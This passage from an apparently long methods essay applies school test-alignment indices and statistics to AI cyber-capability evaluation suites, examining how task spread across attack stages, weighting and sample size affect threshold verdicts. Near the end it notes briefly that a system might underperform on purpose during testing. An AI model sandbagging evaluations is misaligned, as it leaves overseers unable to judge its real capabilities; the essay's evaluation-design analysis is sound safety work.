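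For a threshold verdict, the minimum is arguably more useful than the index. On two tasks, a system can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky or unlucky attempt can change its score by 50 percentage points. Webb's reasoning for a minimum of six also applies to attack stages, though his reliability estimate is for school questions and may not hold for cyber tasks.

If the attack stages are treated as standards instead of objectives, the balance index no longer measures how evenly the tasks are spread over the stages, because Webb calculates it within each standard and never between standards. In results published by the Florida Department of Education, six reviewers rated a fifth-grade mathematics test of 50 items on five standards, such as measurement and algebraic thinking. All five standards met the six-item rule, and only measurement had a "weak" balance. That rating measures how evenly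 the measurement questions cover the objectives under measurement, not whether the test as a whole has too much measurement and too little algebra.

If each attack stage were a standard, the index would likewise describe how evenly the 16 reconnaissance tasks cover different kinds of reconnaissance. A suite could have an index above 0.7 at every stage and still have most of its tasks at one stage. Evaluators who use this version would need to compare the stages separately, which they could do by listing the number of tasks at each.

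### How well reviewers agree

All these calculations depend on knowing which stage each task tests. In school studies, reviewers often disagree about what a test item measures, even after training.

Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2005), in *Measurement Issues in the Alignment of Standards and Assessments*, asked 20 raters, a mix of university faculty and high school mathematics teachers, to compare California's Golden State Examination in High School Mathematics with the University of California's statement of the mathematics entering students should know. For each item, the raters chose a primary and a secondary topic, judged how central the topic was and rated the depth of knowledge. Their judgements varied considerably, and how well aligned the test looked depended on which raters the researchers included.

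Most alignment studies have far fewer than 20 reviewers, so the researchers also worked out what smaller panels would have found. They formed every possible panel of three teachers and three faculty members, and counted a panel as agreeing on an item if at least four of the six gave the same answer (a 65% threshold). Panels agreed on the broad content category for between about 75% and 100% of the 42 items, but some agreed on the specific topic for as few as 50%. A state that hired one panel of six might therefore have found agreement on nearly every item, while another equally qualified panel would have agreed on only half.

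Herman, Webb and Zuniga (2003), in *Alignment and college admissions*, had earlier drawn a more favourable conclusion about the same examination, also with 20 raters. They found moderate to strong agreement between faculty and teachers on topics and categories, and good alignment overall. Both reports can be right, because two groups can give similar answers on average while individuals within each group disagree. The difference still suggests that the conclusions depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement.

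Joan Herman and Noreen Webb then worked with Norman Webb on the study that found weaker alignment after accounting for disagreement. They used data from three earlier studies, in Michigan, Tennessee and California. They recalculated the results for all four criteria using only the items on which either a bare majority or a clear majority of reviewers agreed, and then applied the usual cutoffs. The conclusions about each criterion often changed.

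Range falls when a majority of reviewers must agree on a match. If one reviewer out of six matches an item to an objective that nobody else chose, the objective counts as covered in that reviewer's results and raises the panel's average. Under a majority rule, that match is dropped, and the objective may have no items left.

The effect on balance is less predictable, as the 40-task suite shows. Suppose the reviewers can't agree on how to classify the two tasks on actions on objectives, because some think they test command and control. Under a majority rule, the analysts would set both tasks aside. The index would then rise from 0.686 to 0.702, as if the evaluators had deleted them. The stricter procedure would turn a near miss into a pass by removing the last stage from the calculation. Evaluators who require agreement should therefore report which tasks they set aside and which stages those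 tasks might have tested.

Without a majority rule, disagreement between reviewers can also inflate the index, as D'Agostino and colleagues noticed in Arizona. If reviewers assigned a fifth of the 40 tasks to stages at random, their errors would on average spread over all seven stages. This would shrink every surplus and shortfall by a fifth, making the suite look better balanced. If the analysts pooled all the reviewers' hits, the index would be about 0.75. Random answers on just two of the 40 tasks would be enough to bring it to about 0.701.

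Reviewers probably disagree more when the list of objectives is longer. When Norman Webb and four co-authors examined 34 alignment studies in 2005, pairs of reviewers usually agreed on the broad goal for an item. But in nearly two thirds of the studies, they chose the same specific objective less than half the time, and agreement was lowest where the list of objectives was longest. Splitting reconnaissance into four objectives could therefore raise the index both through the arithmetic and because reviewers would disagree more about which objective each task belongs to.

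Disagreement between reviewers doesn't always change the verdict. In *Examining the Impact of a Consensus Approach to Content Alignment Studies*, Russell and Moncaleano (2020) studied twelve tests from the Massachusetts state programme. Panels discussed every item on which they had no consensus, and members could then change their ratings. The discussions increased agreement, but for 11 of the 12 tests they had very little effect on the overall judgement of alignment. This is good evidence that reviewers' differences often cancel out when there are many items and the results are well clear of the cutoffs. It is less reassuring for a suite at 0.686, which is close to the cutoff. If three of five reviewers decided that one reconnaissance task was really about delivery, the average of the five reviewers' indices would be 0.701.

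The instructions matter too. In *Judging Alignment of Curriculum-Based Measures in Mathematics and Common Core Standards* (Morton, 2013), groups of three judges rated sixth-grade mathematics items. The judges unanimously rated 72% of the items as aligned, and at least two thirds of them rated 92% as aligned, although some judges were harsher than others. These figures are higher than many of those for matching items to objectives, but deciding whether an item fits the standards is probably easier than choosing the objective it fits best.

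In a 2008 experiment, D'Agostino and colleagues randomly assigned 49 subject experts either to find the matching objective for each item or to rate a match that someone else had proposed. Rating took about 25% less time, but the results of the two methods correlated at only 0.59. The researchers suspected that experts who rated a proposed match were more inclined to agree with it. If an AI company labels its tasks by stage and asks outside experts to confirm the labels, the experts may agree for the same reason. The company would learn more by giving them unlabeled tasks and asking them to assign the stages.

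The company also should not rely on its own staff to do the matching. In Nebraska, employees of two test publishers judged considerably more items to be aligned with the state's English goals than panels of teachers did. The Maryland Assessment Research Center recommends that states use an independent agency for alignment studies instead of the company that wrote the test. Cyber evaluators who keep their tasks secret would have to give independent reviewers confidential access.

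### Tasks that span several stages

Many realistic cyber tasks test more than one stage, so reviewers must decide how many hits to record for each task. In the Florida study, reviewers recorded an average of about 70 hits on the 50 items, with a standard deviation across reviewers of about nine. Some of the extra hits may come from questions worth several points, as in Illinois, but the variation suggests that some reviewers were much more willing than others to record them.

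Suppose that one of the eight exploitation tasks in the 40-task suite also requires the system to secure a foothold and open a channel to the compromised machine after the break-in. A strict reviewer records one hit, on exploitation, while a more generous reviewer records three, the most that Webb allows, on exploitation, installation, and command and control. The table shows how the index changes.

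| How reviewers count the hits | Total hits | Index |
|---|---|---|
| One hit for every task | 40 | 0.686 |
| One exploitation task also counts for installation and for command and control | 42 | 0.714 |
| Four exploitation tasks also count for those two stages | 48 | 0.780 |
| All eight exploitation tasks also count for reconnaissance | 48 | 0.619 |

The decision about a single task can change the rating from "weak" to "met". Dividing one hit equally among the three stages, as a compromise, also results in a pass, at 0.702.

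The last row uses an equally plausible rule. Breaking into a system usually requires looking around first, so a reviewer could argue that every exploitation task also tests reconnaissance. Counting the tasks this way adds eight hits to reconnaissance, which already has the most, and lowers the index to 0.619.

Multiple hits also make the six-item rule easier to meet. If four exploitation tasks also count for installation and for command and control, each of those two stages has seven hits, and the number of stages that fail drops from five to three. According to Martone and Sireci, Webb originally let reviewers of school tests match an item to objectives under different standards, but he later stopped allowing this because it could make a test appear to support more standards than it did. His later rule would limit a task to one stage if each attack stage is a standard, but the same task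 could still count for three if the stages are objectives under one standard.

Three hits from one task don't provide three separate results if evaluators record only whether the system completed the whole task. A system that fails to break in then gets the same zero as one that breaks in and loses its foothold. The suite would appear to have seven tasks on installation, but four of them could measure installation only if the system first succeeded at exploitation. A sensible rule would be to record a hit only for a stage that evaluators score separately, for example with a checkpoint. A long task would then count for three stages if it had three checkpoints, but for only one if evaluators scored it as a single pass or fail at the end.

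## Porter's index: a stated target in place of equal shares

Webb's index compares the spread of tasks with equal shares, however reviewers count and group them, and equal shares may be the wrong ideal for attack stages. Stages differ in difficulty, and a stage whose tasks range from trivial to extremely hard needs more tasks to show where a system starts to fail. Attackers may also use AI much more at some stages than at others. Some stages hold attackers back more than others, so a system that makes one of those easier is a bigger worry than one that helps with something most attackers can already do.

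These considerations can conflict. Evaluators who go by how often attackers use AI might want many reconnaissance tasks, while those who go by what stops attackers might want more tasks on later stages.

Forte made a similar objection to equal shares in school tests. Martone and Sireci report that Robert Rothman, who helped develop Achieve's method, and his colleagues reviewed tests in five states and found too many items on the less important objectives. Webb's index can't detect that fault, because it would have the same value if the surplus were on the most important objectives.

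### Porter's formula

In 2002 Andrew Porter, an education researcher, published an index that compares a test with any stated distribution of content:

Porter's index = 1 − ½ Σ |x_i − y_i|

For a cyber suite, x_i is the share of tasks at stage i, and y_i is the share that stage should have. The y_i values together form the target profile.

The formula has a simpler form. For any two numbers, |x − y| equals x + y minus twice the smaller of them. Each profile adds up to 1, so the sum of the differences is 2 minus twice the sum of the smaller shares. Halving this and subtracting it from 1 leaves:

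Porter's index = Σ min(x_i, y_i)

The index is therefore the overlap between the two profiles. Researchers often interpret it as the proportion of content that two sources share (Fulmer and Polikoff, 2014, *Tests of alignment among assessment, standards, and instruction*).

Webb's index is the special case in which y_i is 1/O for every objective with at least one hit and 0 for every other objective. His target therefore depends on which objectives the test hits, so deleting all the tasks at a stage could raise the index.

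When evaluators set a target weight for each stage in advance, leaving a stage untested lowers the highest possible index by that stage's weight. If "actions on objectives" has a weight of 20%, a suite with no tasks for that stage can't score above 0.80.

A fixed target also makes it harder to raise the index by splitting stages. Dividing reconnaissance into four objectives raised the 40-task suite's score on Webb's index from 0.686 to 0.90. Splitting a stage cannot raise Porter's index as long as the new objectives share the old stage's weight. Merging stages can still raise it, as with Webb's index.

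### How the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum build two profiles

Porter's index is part of a method called the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum (SEC), which Porter and John Smithson developed to compare what states expect, what tests measure and what teachers teach. Raters put all three into the same grid, in which each row is a topic and each column is one of five kinds of thinking: memorising, performing procedures, communicating understanding, solving non-routine problems, and making or proving general claims.

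To profile the standards, raters break the document into its smallest statements and place them in the grid. They also place each test item in up to three cells. Dividing the count in each cell by the total gives one set of shares for the standards and one for the test, and Porter's index compares the two sets cell by cell.

The shares for teaching come from surveys. Teachers choose one class, estimate how much time they spent on each topic over a set period, and say how much emphasis they gave each kind of thinking. In a six-state study that Martone and Sireci describe, 600 teachers from 200 schools completed surveys and at least four raters coded each test. The surveys cost less than classroom observation, but they depend on teachers' memories.

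SEC has no pass mark, which Bowzer and Dyke consider a significant difference from Webb's method. Users are supposed to compare indices with one another. For instance, a state's test should match its own standards better than it matches another state's. But the six-state study found that indices within states were similar to those between states. The average match between a state's teaching and its test ranged from 0.23 in eighth-grade science to 0.42 in fourth-grade mathematics. All of these averages would have fallen below a cutoff of 0.7, partly because the grids are so detailed.

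Evaluators could build the profile of a cyber suite in much the same way, but the target would be harder to set, because a threshold definition has too few statements to derive weights by counting them. The weights would have to come from another source, such as records of past attacks, a survey of people who investigate them, or an analysis like Google DeepMind's of which stages cost attackers most.

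### The forty-task suite against two targets

Suppose that two teams write target profiles for the 40-task suite. One team gives more weight to the late stages and the other to reconnaissance. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks. (The targets and results are illustrative arithmetic.)

| Stage | Tasks in the suite | Equal shares | Late-weighted target | Reconnaissance-weighted target |
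|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 16 | 5.7 | 2 (5%) | 16 (40%) |
| Weaponization | 4 | 5.7 | 4 (10%) | 6 (15%) |
| Delivery | 4 | 5.7 | 4 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| Exploitation | 8 | 5.7 | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) |
| Installation | 3 | 5.7 | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| Command and control | 3 | 5.7 | 6 (15%) | 2 (5%) |
| Actions on objectives | 2 | 5.7 | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| **Porter's index** | | **0.686** | **0.65** | **0.90** |

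The evaluators would have to replace 14 reconnaissance tasks with tasks on exploitation and later stages to match the late-weighted target. Matching the other target would require replacing only four tasks, none of them on reconnaissance.

Anyone who uses the late-weighted target assumes that the threshold concerns attacks a system carries out by itself, and that success after the break-in is the best evidence of that ability. A government agency worried about autonomous attacks could defend both assumptions. It would also have to accept that two tasks are enough to test reconnaissance, which is reasonable if nearly every system does reconnaissance well but risky if some fail at it.

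The reconnaissance-weighted target makes more sense for a threshold about helping human attackers. A company's misuse team could defend this weighting if its records showed that attackers mainly used AI to study their intended victims, and that this help made attacks cheaper or more frequent. Frequent use alone would be a weak argument, since it might only reflect what current systems are good at. A target based on those records could then miss the new abilities that a threshold is supposed to detect.

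For most thresholds about autonomous attacks, a target closer to the late-weighted one seems more sensible. The exact percentages are debatable, but moving 5% of the target's weight between stages changes the index by at most 0.05.

The two teams could also compromise on a suite with 9, 5, 4, 8, 4, 4 and 6 tasks, in chain order, which is halfway between their targets and scores 0.80 against both. The evaluators could build it by replacing seven reconnaissance tasks, four of them with actions-on-objectives tasks.

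A stated target is also easy to abuse, because evaluators who choose the weights after counting their tasks can match them to the suite's own shares and get a perfect 1. As with the list of objectives, they should set the target before they count.

### How high an index can get by chance

Two unrelated profiles usually overlap to some degree, so an index well above 0 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone planned the match. *Estimating Critical Values for Strength of Alignment Among Curriculum, Assessments, and Instruction* (Fulmer, 2011) uses a simulation to estimate the range of values that could occur by chance. It generates random tables under given coding conditions and calculates Porter's index for each. An index above the resulting critical value is unlikely to be due to chance.

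Fulmer and Polikoff apply these results to two tests. In New York, raters had coded a physics test and its standards into 30 cells, with five topics and six levels of thinking. The index was 0.80, against a chance value of 0.689, and the difference was statistically significant. For Virginia's sixth-grade English test, the grid had 315 cells, with 63 topics and five levels. The index was only 0.31, but the chance value was also lower, at 0.294, and the difference was not significant.

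Judging from the significance tests, the index would have had to reach roughly 0.77 in New York and 0.35 in Virginia to be significant at the usual 5% level. An index of 0.7 would therefore have been consistent with chance in New York but a very good match in Virginia.

The index depends on the number of tasks as well as the number of cells. The table below shows the average index for a suite whose tasks fall into categories at random, when the target is equal shares. The calculation is illustrative and simpler than Fulmer's simulation, because only the suite varies and the target stays fixed.

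| Categories | 12 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The average index under random placement falls as categories are added, because a small number of tasks can't cover them evenly, and rises as tasks are added, because random differences even out. For 12 tasks on seven stages, random placement would produce about 0.7. For 40 tasks, 0.7 is a lenient cutoff, yet the suite's 0.686 is below it. If evaluators sorted the same 40 tasks into 30 categories, for example by technique and difficulty, 0.7 would be above the random average.

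The chance value also depends on the target. Assigning 40 tasks to stages at random would give an average of about 0.77 against the late-weighted target, so the suite's 0.65 is worse than chance. Against the reconnaissance-weighted target, the random average would be about 0.68, far below the suite's 0.90.

A fixed cutoff of 0.7 therefore makes little sense for suites of different sizes or with different targets. Evaluators could report the chance value next to the index, but scoring above chance is a low bar for a threshold verdict. A suite could easily score above chance and still have too few tasks at the stage that matters most.

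The chance value depends on how the raters worked. Polikoff and Fulmer (2013), in *Refining Methods for Estimating Critical Values for an Alignment Index*, extended the simulation to include the number of raters, how well they agreed, how often they split an item between cells, and realistic sizes for the grid and the documents. They found that these features could heavily influence conclusions about relative alignment. A critical value from one study may therefore be wrong for another with the same number of items.

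Another weakness is that a single index doesn't show where two documents differ. In a 2014 paper, Fulmer and Polikoff fitted a regression model to the counts in the grid to check whether the test and the standards had different proportions of each topic and each level of thinking. The New York documents did not differ significantly by topic, but they did by level. About 59% of the test's points were for applying knowledge, compared with 44% in the standards, and the test had no points for analysis. The state could have improved the match without changing the mix of topics.

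The same approach would be useful for cyber tasks coded by both stage and difficulty. A suite might have the right number of command-and-control tasks but only easy ones, and a target that covers only stages would not reveal this. But Fulmer and Polikoff's model can't test individual cells, so reviewers would still need to read the tasks.

### Whether alignment predicts performance

This arithmetic does not show that an aligned test is a better measure. Traynor (2014), in *Examining Alignment Indices’ Validity as Measures of Test Content Representativeness*, looked for outside evidence in mathematics data from 11 states. If teachers follow the written curriculum, pupils should do better on questions about content it emphasises, and a good measure of alignment should help predict which questions they get right.

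Traynor combined SEC data with results from the 2007 rounds of two large assessments, the American NAEP and the international TIMSS, and controlled for other characteristics of the states and questions that might affect performance. In eighth grade, the alignment measure was not significantly related to the proportion of pupils who answered a question correctly, regardless of how much the curriculum emphasised that kind of content.

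The fourth-grade results were slightly better. SEC measures a topic's emphasis in the curriculum by the share of objectives that concern it, and these shares related in the expected way to other measures of emphasis. Traynor calls this weak support for the measure. This check matters for target profiles because a curriculum might list many objectives on a topic only because its writers like detail.

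The eighth-grade result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the index, because teachers may not have followed the curriculum closely. In that case, even a perfect measure of alignment might not have predicted pupils' answers. Traynor suggests that other evidence may matter more, such as whether independent panels with different trainers reach the same results.

The link between emphasis and performance is even less relevant for a cyber suite, since nobody teaches an AI system from the wording of a threshold. A more useful study would compare several target profiles to see which gives scores that best predict how far systems get in complete simulated attacks. If equal shares predicted this as well as any expert's weights, evaluators would have good reason to keep Webb's simpler index.

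## How a surplus of reconnaissance tasks changes a threshold verdict

How much an uneven suite distorts a threshold verdict depends on how evaluators turn results into a decision. The simplest rule is a pass mark. Suppose evaluators decide that an AI system has reached the threshold if its pooled score on the 40-task suite is at least 50%. Real verdicts usually involve more judgement, but a fixed mark makes the effect of the surplus easy to follow.

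Suppose also that the evaluators test two systems and know exactly how often each succeeds at each stage. (Every figure calculated for these systems and for variants of the suite is illustrative arithmetic.)

| Stage | Tasks | Weight in the pooled score | System A's success rate | System B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 16 | 40% | 90% | 20% |
| Weaponization | 4 | 10% | 60% | 50% |
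| Delivery | 4 | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Exploitation | 8 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Installation | 3 | 7.5% | 20% | 80% |
| Command and control | 3 | 7.5% | 20% | 80% |
| Actions on objectives | 2 | 5% | 0% | 90% |

The pooled score multiplies each stage's success rate by its share of the tasks and adds up the results:

Pooled score = Σ (n_k/N) × p_k

Here n_k is the number of tasks at stage k, N is the total number of tasks and p_k is the success rate at that stage. Reconnaissance counts eight times as much as actions on objectives, although nobody chose that weighting. A 10-percentage-point improvement in reconnaissance raises a system's pooled score by 4 points, while the same improvement in actions on objectives raises it by half a point.

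System A scores 59% and passes the threshold, but 36 of those 59 points come from reconnaissance. A never achieves the goal of an attack, so it can't complete an attack chain, and its pass is a false alarm for a threshold about autonomous attacks.

System B scores 48.5% and fails, even though it succeeds in 70% to 90% of its attempts at the execution stages. If the threshold concerns help for attackers who can do their own reconnaissance, the evaluators have missed a dangerous capability. B is so close to the threshold that, with one attempt per task, it would pass by chance about half the time, but evaluators could not tell from a score of 51% where B is strong either.

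Evaluators could instead use the stage mean, the unweighted average of the seven success rates, and this would reverse both verdicts. The table also includes two rules that cover only part of the chain.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | 59%, reached | 48.5%, not reached |
| Stage mean | 41%, not reached | 63%, reached |
| Weakest stage | 0%, not reached | 20%, not reached |
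| Mean of the four execution stages | 20%, not reached | 80%, reached |

The choice of weights often matters less than this. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for AI models of genetic sequences, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, with 30 of the tasks in one category. Ranking 40 models by their average over tasks gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their average over categories, with a correlation of 0.988. The largest changes in score were mostly in specialised models and models used outside their own domain, which had very uneven results. In *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), however, which tests methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent, changing the weights of two kinds of query changed which method came first, even though every method's answers stayed the same.

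A and B are an extreme pair because their strengths lie at opposite ends of the chain, and real systems probably resemble each other more. However, a high correlation between rankings does not guarantee the same verdicts when there is a pass mark, because a change of weights can move several systems across the mark without changing their order.

### Why an index above 0.7 prevents neither error

The balance index limits how far the pooled score can be from the stage mean. The gap is largest when a system solves every task at the stages with more than an equal share of tasks and fails everything else. It then equals the suite's total surplus, which is 1 minus the index as long as every stage has tasks. This suite's index is 0.686, so the largest possible gap is 31.4 points. A system that solved all the reconnaissance and exploitation tasks and no others would reach it, with a pooled score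 of 60% and a stage mean of 29%.

A suite at the 0.7 cutoff can therefore still have a gap of 30 points, which is far more than it takes to cause either error. For example, a suite with 14, 6, 5, 6, 4, 4 and 1 tasks, in chain order, has an index of 0.78, which is above the cutoff. But A scores 58% and B scores 49.5%, so both verdicts are still wrong.

Even a perfect index doesn't prevent these errors. With five tasks at each stage, a system that solves everything up to and including exploitation but nothing afterwards scores 57% and would pass, although it can't finish an attack. A system that solves only the tasks after exploitation scores 43% and would fail, although it could do all the later work for someone who had already broken in. Equal numbers of tasks remove the distortion from the surplus, but an average still lets success at one stage make up for failure at another.

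### Autonomous attacks and help for human attackers

A fully autonomous system that gets one attempt at each stage and must succeed at all of them can't complete the chain more often than it succeeds at its weakest stage. The natural rule for a threshold about autonomous attacks is therefore to use the score on the weakest stage. Under this rule, neither A nor B crosses the threshold, because A scores 0% on actions on objectives and B scores 20% on reconnaissance.

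Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning for a threshold about human attackers in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, which claims that a system can't do something dangerous even without safeguards. They ask whether a system could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", and they propose one set of tasks on discovering vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them. They consider the tasks adequate if failing either set implies that this kind of attack is no concern.

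The argument works if the non-expert can't do the part of the attack that the system fails at. But someone who is already good at discovering vulnerabilities needs help only with exploiting them, so a system that failed the discovery tasks could still be dangerous in that person's hands. Evaluators would have to decide which attackers the threshold covers before they could use the result.

If a threshold concerns help for people who can do the other stages themselves, the system's strongest stages matter more. B's 80% average over the execution stages is alarming if those attackers usually get stuck there. Evaluators need to look at the stages that hold attackers back, which Rodriguez and colleagues call bottlenecks and identify from incident data and experts' estimates of the resources an attacker needs for each stage. Looking only at each system's best stage isn't enough, because A is just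 as good at reconnaissance as B is at actions on objectives, and most systems are probably good at something.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though language models write convincing emails and ChatGPT had been released in late 2022. Another organisation's count fell sharply after a free domain-name service shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they accept that attackers may just have been slow to adopt the new tools. If they are right, a high score for writing phishing emails would have been a poor reason to declare a threshold reached.

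Evaluators also need to know how well attackers would do without the system. If attackers already succeed 75% of the time, a system's 80% success rate means little, but even 30% could be a large improvement for attackers who almost always fail. Goemans and colleagues recommend experiments that measure how people at different skill levels perform on the same tasks unaided. With the results, evaluators would set a separate threshold for each stage, which would be much easier to defend than using 50% for every stage.

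### Multiplying the stage rates

Evaluators might estimate how often a system would complete a whole attack by multiplying its success rates at each stage. For A, the product is 0. For B, it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 2%. If a person reliably did the reconnaissance, B's product for the remaining six stages would be 10%. If the person also did weaponization and delivery, it would be 40%.

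This calculation requires the success rate at each stage given that the system has completed the earlier ones, which separate tasks usually don't measure. Evaluators who test command and control on its own have to give the system a compromised machine, which may be easier to work with than one the system broke into itself. But a system that completed the earlier stages may know the network better.

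Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result when some targets are easier than others at every stage. Suppose half of all targets are weakly defended, and a system succeeds in 90% of its attempts against them at each of the seven stages, but in only 10% against the other half. Its average is 50% at every stage, and the product of the averages is 0.8%. But it would complete the chain against 48% of the weak targets, which is 24% of all targets, or about 30 times the product.

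Retries can matter even more. If B could make five independent attempts at each stage without anyone noticing, its chance of getting through reconnaissance would rise from 20% to 67%, and its chance of completing the chain from 2% to 63%. A would still never complete the chain. The 63% is probably too high, because real defenders notice some failures and a system that fails once for lack of knowledge may fail every time. The weakest-stage rule also leaves out retries, since B's 20% is a rate per attempt.

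Finally, the product assumes that an attack needs every stage exactly once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that an attacker may not use every ATT&CK tactic. When an attack uses one tactic several times, the paper's experts estimate a single probability covering all the uses, which avoids assuming that the uses are independent.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows how large the error could be. For one type of attack, its success rates for the separate phases multiply to 0.084, while evidence from a test that requires the system to carry out a connected simulated attack gives 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper calls the gap an open question and does not use the product in its estimates of harm. The phase rates come from an earlier work, so progress in AI between the two may explain part of the gap. Still, where a connected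 test exists, its completion rate is much better evidence than a product of phase rates.

If the independence assumptions held, a pass mark of 50% at the weakest stage would be quite cautious. A system at exactly 50% on all seven stages would pass, but it would complete the chain only 0.8% of the time. It would need about 91% at every stage to complete the chain half the time.

### What a few failures can rule out

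The discussion so far has treated success rates as exact, but evaluators have to estimate them from a limited number of tasks. This uncertainty is a particular problem for a "not reached" verdict, which relies on failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a harmful capability.

Suppose a system fails all n tasks at a stage. If its true success rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

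Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |

A system that fails both actions-on-objectives tasks could thus have a true success rate as high as 78%. Five of the seven stages in the 40-task suite have four tasks or fewer. At those stages, even failing every task can't rule out a success rate of 50%, so no result could support the claim that the system is below the pass mark. To support that claim, a stage needs at least five tasks if the system fails them all, or eight if it solves one.

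The usual error bars hide this problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, explain that the standard formula for the uncertainty of a success rate gives zero when a system fails every task, so two failures would count as proof of inability. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations and found that the standard intervals were usually much too narrow. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. For two failures out of two, these extend to 66% and 71% respectively, lower than 78% but still well above the pass mark. They also advise treating each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, so the other 38 tasks in the suite don't make the result for actions on objectives any more certain.

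Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of a clean result by how much it should change someone's mind. Her method compares the chance of the result under a high success rate with its chance under a lower one. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system's success rate at a stage is equally likely to be 50% or 25%. Two failures reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 31%. Six failures reduce it to 8%, and 16 to about 0.2%.

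Kaur uses this to defend safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If a behaviour is common, a benchmark of modest size is enough to show that it is absent. Rare behaviours need far more tests, and for very rare ones no practical benchmark would be large enough. The same applies to attack stages. A threshold set at a 1% success rate would require 299 attempts without a success, and such a low rate might matter if attackers can easily retry.

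Some inability arguments rely on an even stricter standard. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of being 99% confident that a system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. That would take 4,603 failures in a row on every task. Running that many trials would be very expensive for manipulation, where realistic tests need human participants, and probably also for long cyber exercises.

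A success is different, because one confirmed success shows that the system can do the task. If B solved both actions-on-objectives tasks, the lower 95% bound on its success rate would be only 22%, but the successes would still show that it can act on objectives. Evaluators should therefore look closely at any late-stage success, whatever the pooled score.

All these bounds also assume that the evaluators measured the system's best performance. Goemans and colleagues say that the evaluators might not have put enough effort into prompts, tools and further training, or that the system might have underperformed on purpose. More tasks would not fix either problem, since a system with poor tools could fail 30 tasks as easily as two.

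### Repeated attempts and new tasks

Running the same tasks again takes less work than writing new ones, but evaluators can't count the repeated attempts as separate tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that repeated answers to one question are not independent. If fifteen attempts at each of the two tasks on actions on objectives all failed, the table's upper bound of 10% for 30 results would therefore not apply.

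Miller divides the variance of an average score into two parts:

Variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task/K)/n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. More attempts reduce only the second part, which comes from the system's inconsistency on the same task. The first part comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, and only more tasks can reduce it. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Unlimited attempts at two tasks would then give a standard error of about 20 percentage points, the same as one attempt at each of six tasks.

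How much repetition helps depends on the tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that estimates how much results vary between attempts at the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement of that work by the US standards institute, gives the example of two sets of questions on which AI systems averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the systems were more consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On questions about logical fallacies, it was the other way round. Extra attempts would therefore help more with the fallacies, and extra questions with the tables.

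Repeated attempts are still worth making because an attacker can also try many times, and 15 failures at a task show that the system rarely solves it. Thirty failures on two tasks are good evidence about what NIST calls "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions. But a threshold verdict requires evidence about "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider range of similar questions.

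Going from one to the other usually requires treating the tasks as a random sample, as the 78% bound does. Miller states this assumption openly, describing the questions as drawn from a hypothetical, unseen population. No one has a complete list of possible tasks for an attack stage to sample from, so evaluators write or collect what they can. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that automated grading can favour abilities a machine can easily score. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly.

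A deliberately chosen sample can be better than a random one. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest ways of causing harm, because a system that can't manage those will probably not manage harder ones. On this reasoning, failing two very easy tasks might be stronger evidence that a system can't cause harm than failing six of mixed difficulty. But it is hard to know which tasks are easy for an AI system. In NIST's example of a hard science benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models.

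Tasks can also be too similar. Miller found that on one reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The 16 reconnaissance tasks might likewise consist of four variants for each of four simulated targets. If a system always solved or failed all four variants of a target together, 16 failures would count as only four, and the upper bound would rise from 17% to 53%.

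### Changing the suite or the scoring

The most direct remedy is a minimum number of tasks at each stage. Adding 14 tasks to give every stage at least six would lower the upper bound on the true success rate of a system that fails every actions-on-objectives task from 78% to 39%. It would also make the weakest-stage rule less erratic. Suppose the rule requires a system to solve at least half the tasks at each stage, with one attempt per task. A system with a true success rate of 80% at every stage would fail the rule 28% of the time on the 40-task suite, usually because of bad luck at a stage with very few tasks, but only 9% of the time on the 54-task suite.

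The minimum doesn't correct the pooled score, however. On the 54-task suite, which has an index of 0.84, B passes with 55%, but A also passes with 50.4%, so the false alarm remains.

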